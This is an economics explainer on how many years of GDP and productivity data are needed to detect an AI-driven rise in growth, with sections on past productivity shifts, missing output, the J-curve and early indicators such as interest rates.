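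Two points is a reasonable round number, but the variability depends on the period and the measure. In the official annual figures, the standard deviation of GDP growth was about 2.3 points from 1950 to 2019 and about 1.5 points in the calmer years from 1985 to 2019. For growth in output per hour, it was about 1.2 points over those same calmer years.

| Standard deviation of yearly growth | Years to detect a one-point step | Years to detect faster growth if the rate rises 0.2 points a year | Years to detect that the rate is still rising |
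|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (output per hour, 1985–2019) | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 1.5 (GDP, 1985–2019) | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 2.0 (round number) | 16 | 11 | 17 |
| 2.3 (GDP, 1950–2019) | 21 | 12 | 19 |

The second row shows why a growth effect and an acceleration are hard to tell apart. After nine years, average growth is one percentage point above its old rate in both cases, and the test detects a change in both. It takes another five years to establish that growth is still rising in the acceleration case.

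These estimates of the wait are optimistic. Even if the step is real, the data have only about an even chance of passing the test by the stated year. Raising that chance to 80 percent roughly doubles the wait for a one-point step, from 9 years to 18 in the second row. The formula also assumes that the old growth rate is known exactly, and if economists have to estimate it from 35 earlier years, the 9 years become 12. Someone who picks the starting date after seeing the data will also find apparent breaks by chance more often than the test allows for.

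The pickup in productivity growth since 2019 is not yet statistically significant. Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in 2007–2019, but annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors. The period since ChatGPT's release is even shorter, so a change of the same size would be harder to detect.

Because the formula squares the size of the step, large effects show quickly and small ones almost never do. Growth of 15 percent would be 13 points above normal, more than five standard deviations by any of these measures, so a single year would be enough to detect it. American GDP has grown that fast only during the mobilisation for the Second World War. A three-point step might take a year or two. An addition of 0.15 points a year, in line with the most cautious forecasts, would take 400 years to detect with σ at 1.5.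 Those forecasts expect the boost to fade after about ten years, so GDP growth can never confirm them, though it can count against the bold forecasts.

### How long it took in 1973 and 1995

American productivity growth slowed around 1973 and sped up around 1995, and economists were slow to recognise both changes. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, compared economists' forecasts from those periods with the data available at the time. A simple rule describes how the forecasts changed:

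new estimate = old estimate + k × (latest growth − old estimate)

The number k is the share of each surprise that forecasters treat as permanent. If k is 0.1 a year and growth steps up by one point, forecasters will have recognised about 0.4 points of the change after five years and 0.65 after ten. With a higher k, they would recognise the change sooner, but they would also revise their long-run views after every recession.

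Learning this slowly was sensible, and it had consequences. The president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of potential output in stages during the 1970s and was still lowering it at the end of the decade. In the 1990s, the debate was still unsettled four years into the computer boom.

Other data can shorten the wait. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, added wages and consumer spending to the productivity figures. If productivity has shifted to a faster trend, competition for workers should raise pay, and people who expect higher incomes should spend more. A temporary burst should have less effect on pay or spending. Kahn and Rich assume that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth state, and use all three series to estimate which. An earlier version, the conference paper *Tracking the new economy*, found that productivity data alone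 were not enough to establish a change.

Kahn and Rich calculated that their method would have detected the 1990s change in productivity growth within two years, but they built the model knowing what had happened. The method did worse with a change that nobody had yet identified. In 2006, they reported in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that the trend remained strong despite some weak recent data. Productivity growth had already slowed around 2004, and it stayed slow for more than a decade.

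The same reasoning, applied informally to 2026, gives little support for a new trend. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. But pay may be a worse guide than it was in the 1990s. If machines take over tasks and more income goes to the machines' owners, productivity could move to a faster trend while wages lag behind.

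### What GDP can hide

Some benefits of AI may never enter GDP, and others will enter late. To see how much growth could go missing, let u be the value of uncounted output as a fraction of measured output:

true output = measured output × (1 + u)

If u is the ratio of uncounted output to GDP, the growth that GDP misses each year is the change in ln(1 + u). GDP understates growth only while u is rising, so measured growth is correct if u is large but constant.

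| Growth missing from GDP, points a year | Uncounted output needed after 5 years, compared with measured output | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 | 5 percent | 11 percent |
| 3 | 16 percent | 35 percent |
| 8 | 49 percent | 123 percent |

GDP could easily miss a modest rise in the level of output. But if output were growing 10 percent a year while measured growth was 2 percent, the uncounted part of the economy would become larger than the measured part within ten years.

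Free services are the most familiar omission from GDP. If someone drafts a will with a free chatbot, GDP does not include the draft, and if they would otherwise have paid a lawyer, GDP is lower than it would have been. GDP could miss a few percent of output this way. This omission could hide an acceleration in growth only if free services kept taking up a larger share of people's consumption.

Price indexes can cause a similar error. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the programs now include AI features. If statisticians treat an improved program as the old one at a higher price, they count the improvement as inflation instead of output. A steady error of this kind could hide faster growth, but the error would have to increase over time to hide accelerating growth.

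### Why falling prices shrink AI's weight

Steep price falls work differently, because GDP can leave out most of a boom in AI use even when statisticians measure every sale correctly. Real GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose people spend 1 percent of GDP on AI services, and each year use doubles and the price falls by two thirds. Total spending on AI then falls by a third each year, and so does its weight. The first doubling adds about 0.7 points to growth, the second 0.5 and the third 0.3. Even if use kept doubling forever, the additions would total only about 2 percent of GDP.

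So an acceleration in the amount of work AI does could appear in GDP as a small level effect. The shrinking weight is correct in the sense that another chatbot answer is worth little to someone who already has plenty of them, which is the weak-links limit applied to the statistics. But it also makes GDP a poor measure of how fast AI itself is advancing.

### The productivity J-curve

When firms adopt a new technology, they also retrain staff, redesign jobs and rewrite procedures. This work is an investment, but the national accounts mostly leave it out. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and assigns five of them to reorganise the business around AI. Sales fall by 5 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although the five are producing something valuable. Once the new system works, sales rise, and productivity seems to grow faster than it really does because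 the accounts don't include the earlier investment as an input.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the dip and later rise in measured productivity. They estimate that counting computer-related investment of this kind would put American TFP in 2017 about 16 percent above the official level.

The J-curve can hide a level effect for several years, and it can also hide the start of an acceleration, because firms may reorganise most when AI is improving fastest. But hiding three extra percentage points of annual growth for five years would require additional uncounted investment worth 16 percent of output, and firms could not keep raising that share for long. Later the error reverses, and gains from earlier investments could look like a new acceleration.

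A survey of American executives fits this account. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is widespread but shallow, and that measured gains are smaller than executives believe. The firms may still be paying to reorganise, or the executives may be overestimating their gains, and the survey can't settle which. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the National Academies also expect the full gains to require further investment by firms that adopt AI.

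### Earlier signs

Some evidence of faster growth could appear years before a clear change in GDP. Investment is already high, but it mostly shows what companies expect. Revenue from AI services is better evidence, because customers keep paying only if they think the services are worth the price. But those customers may just be switching from other suppliers without producing any more.

Interest rates reflect expectations across the whole economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. In the standard theory, where θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption:

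real interest rate = people's impatience + θ × expected growth per person

If θ is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point. If investors believed forecasts of sustained double-digit growth, long-term rates would therefore be very high. Edge and colleagues found that when people learn slowly about a change in productivity growth, long-term rates rise only gradually, so low rates would not rule out a change that has already begun.

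Rising interest rates would be hard to interpret too. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data-centre investment is pushing rates up, while weak housing investment is offsetting that pressure for now. A construction boom can raise rates even if AI never makes anyone more productive. Inflation also affects rates, and prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, so the useful measure is the rate investors expect to earn after inflation.

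Productivity in separate industries may be more revealing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has risen unusually fast since generative AI appeared. The sector includes software publishers and is a likely place for AI to help first, but it is small. If an industry with 6 percent of output grows five percentage points faster than before, it raises total growth by only 0.3 points. A lasting rise in productivity in health care, construction or retail would matter more. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

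The share of tasks that machines do is the most direct measure of whether growth might accelerate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which by their formula adds 2.4 percentage points to growth. If that rate rose to 5 percent, automation would add about 7 points. Surveys that only record whether a firm uses AI will miss such a change, because an office can use AI every day while people still do nearly all the work. A better survey would record each year which tasks people have stopped doing.
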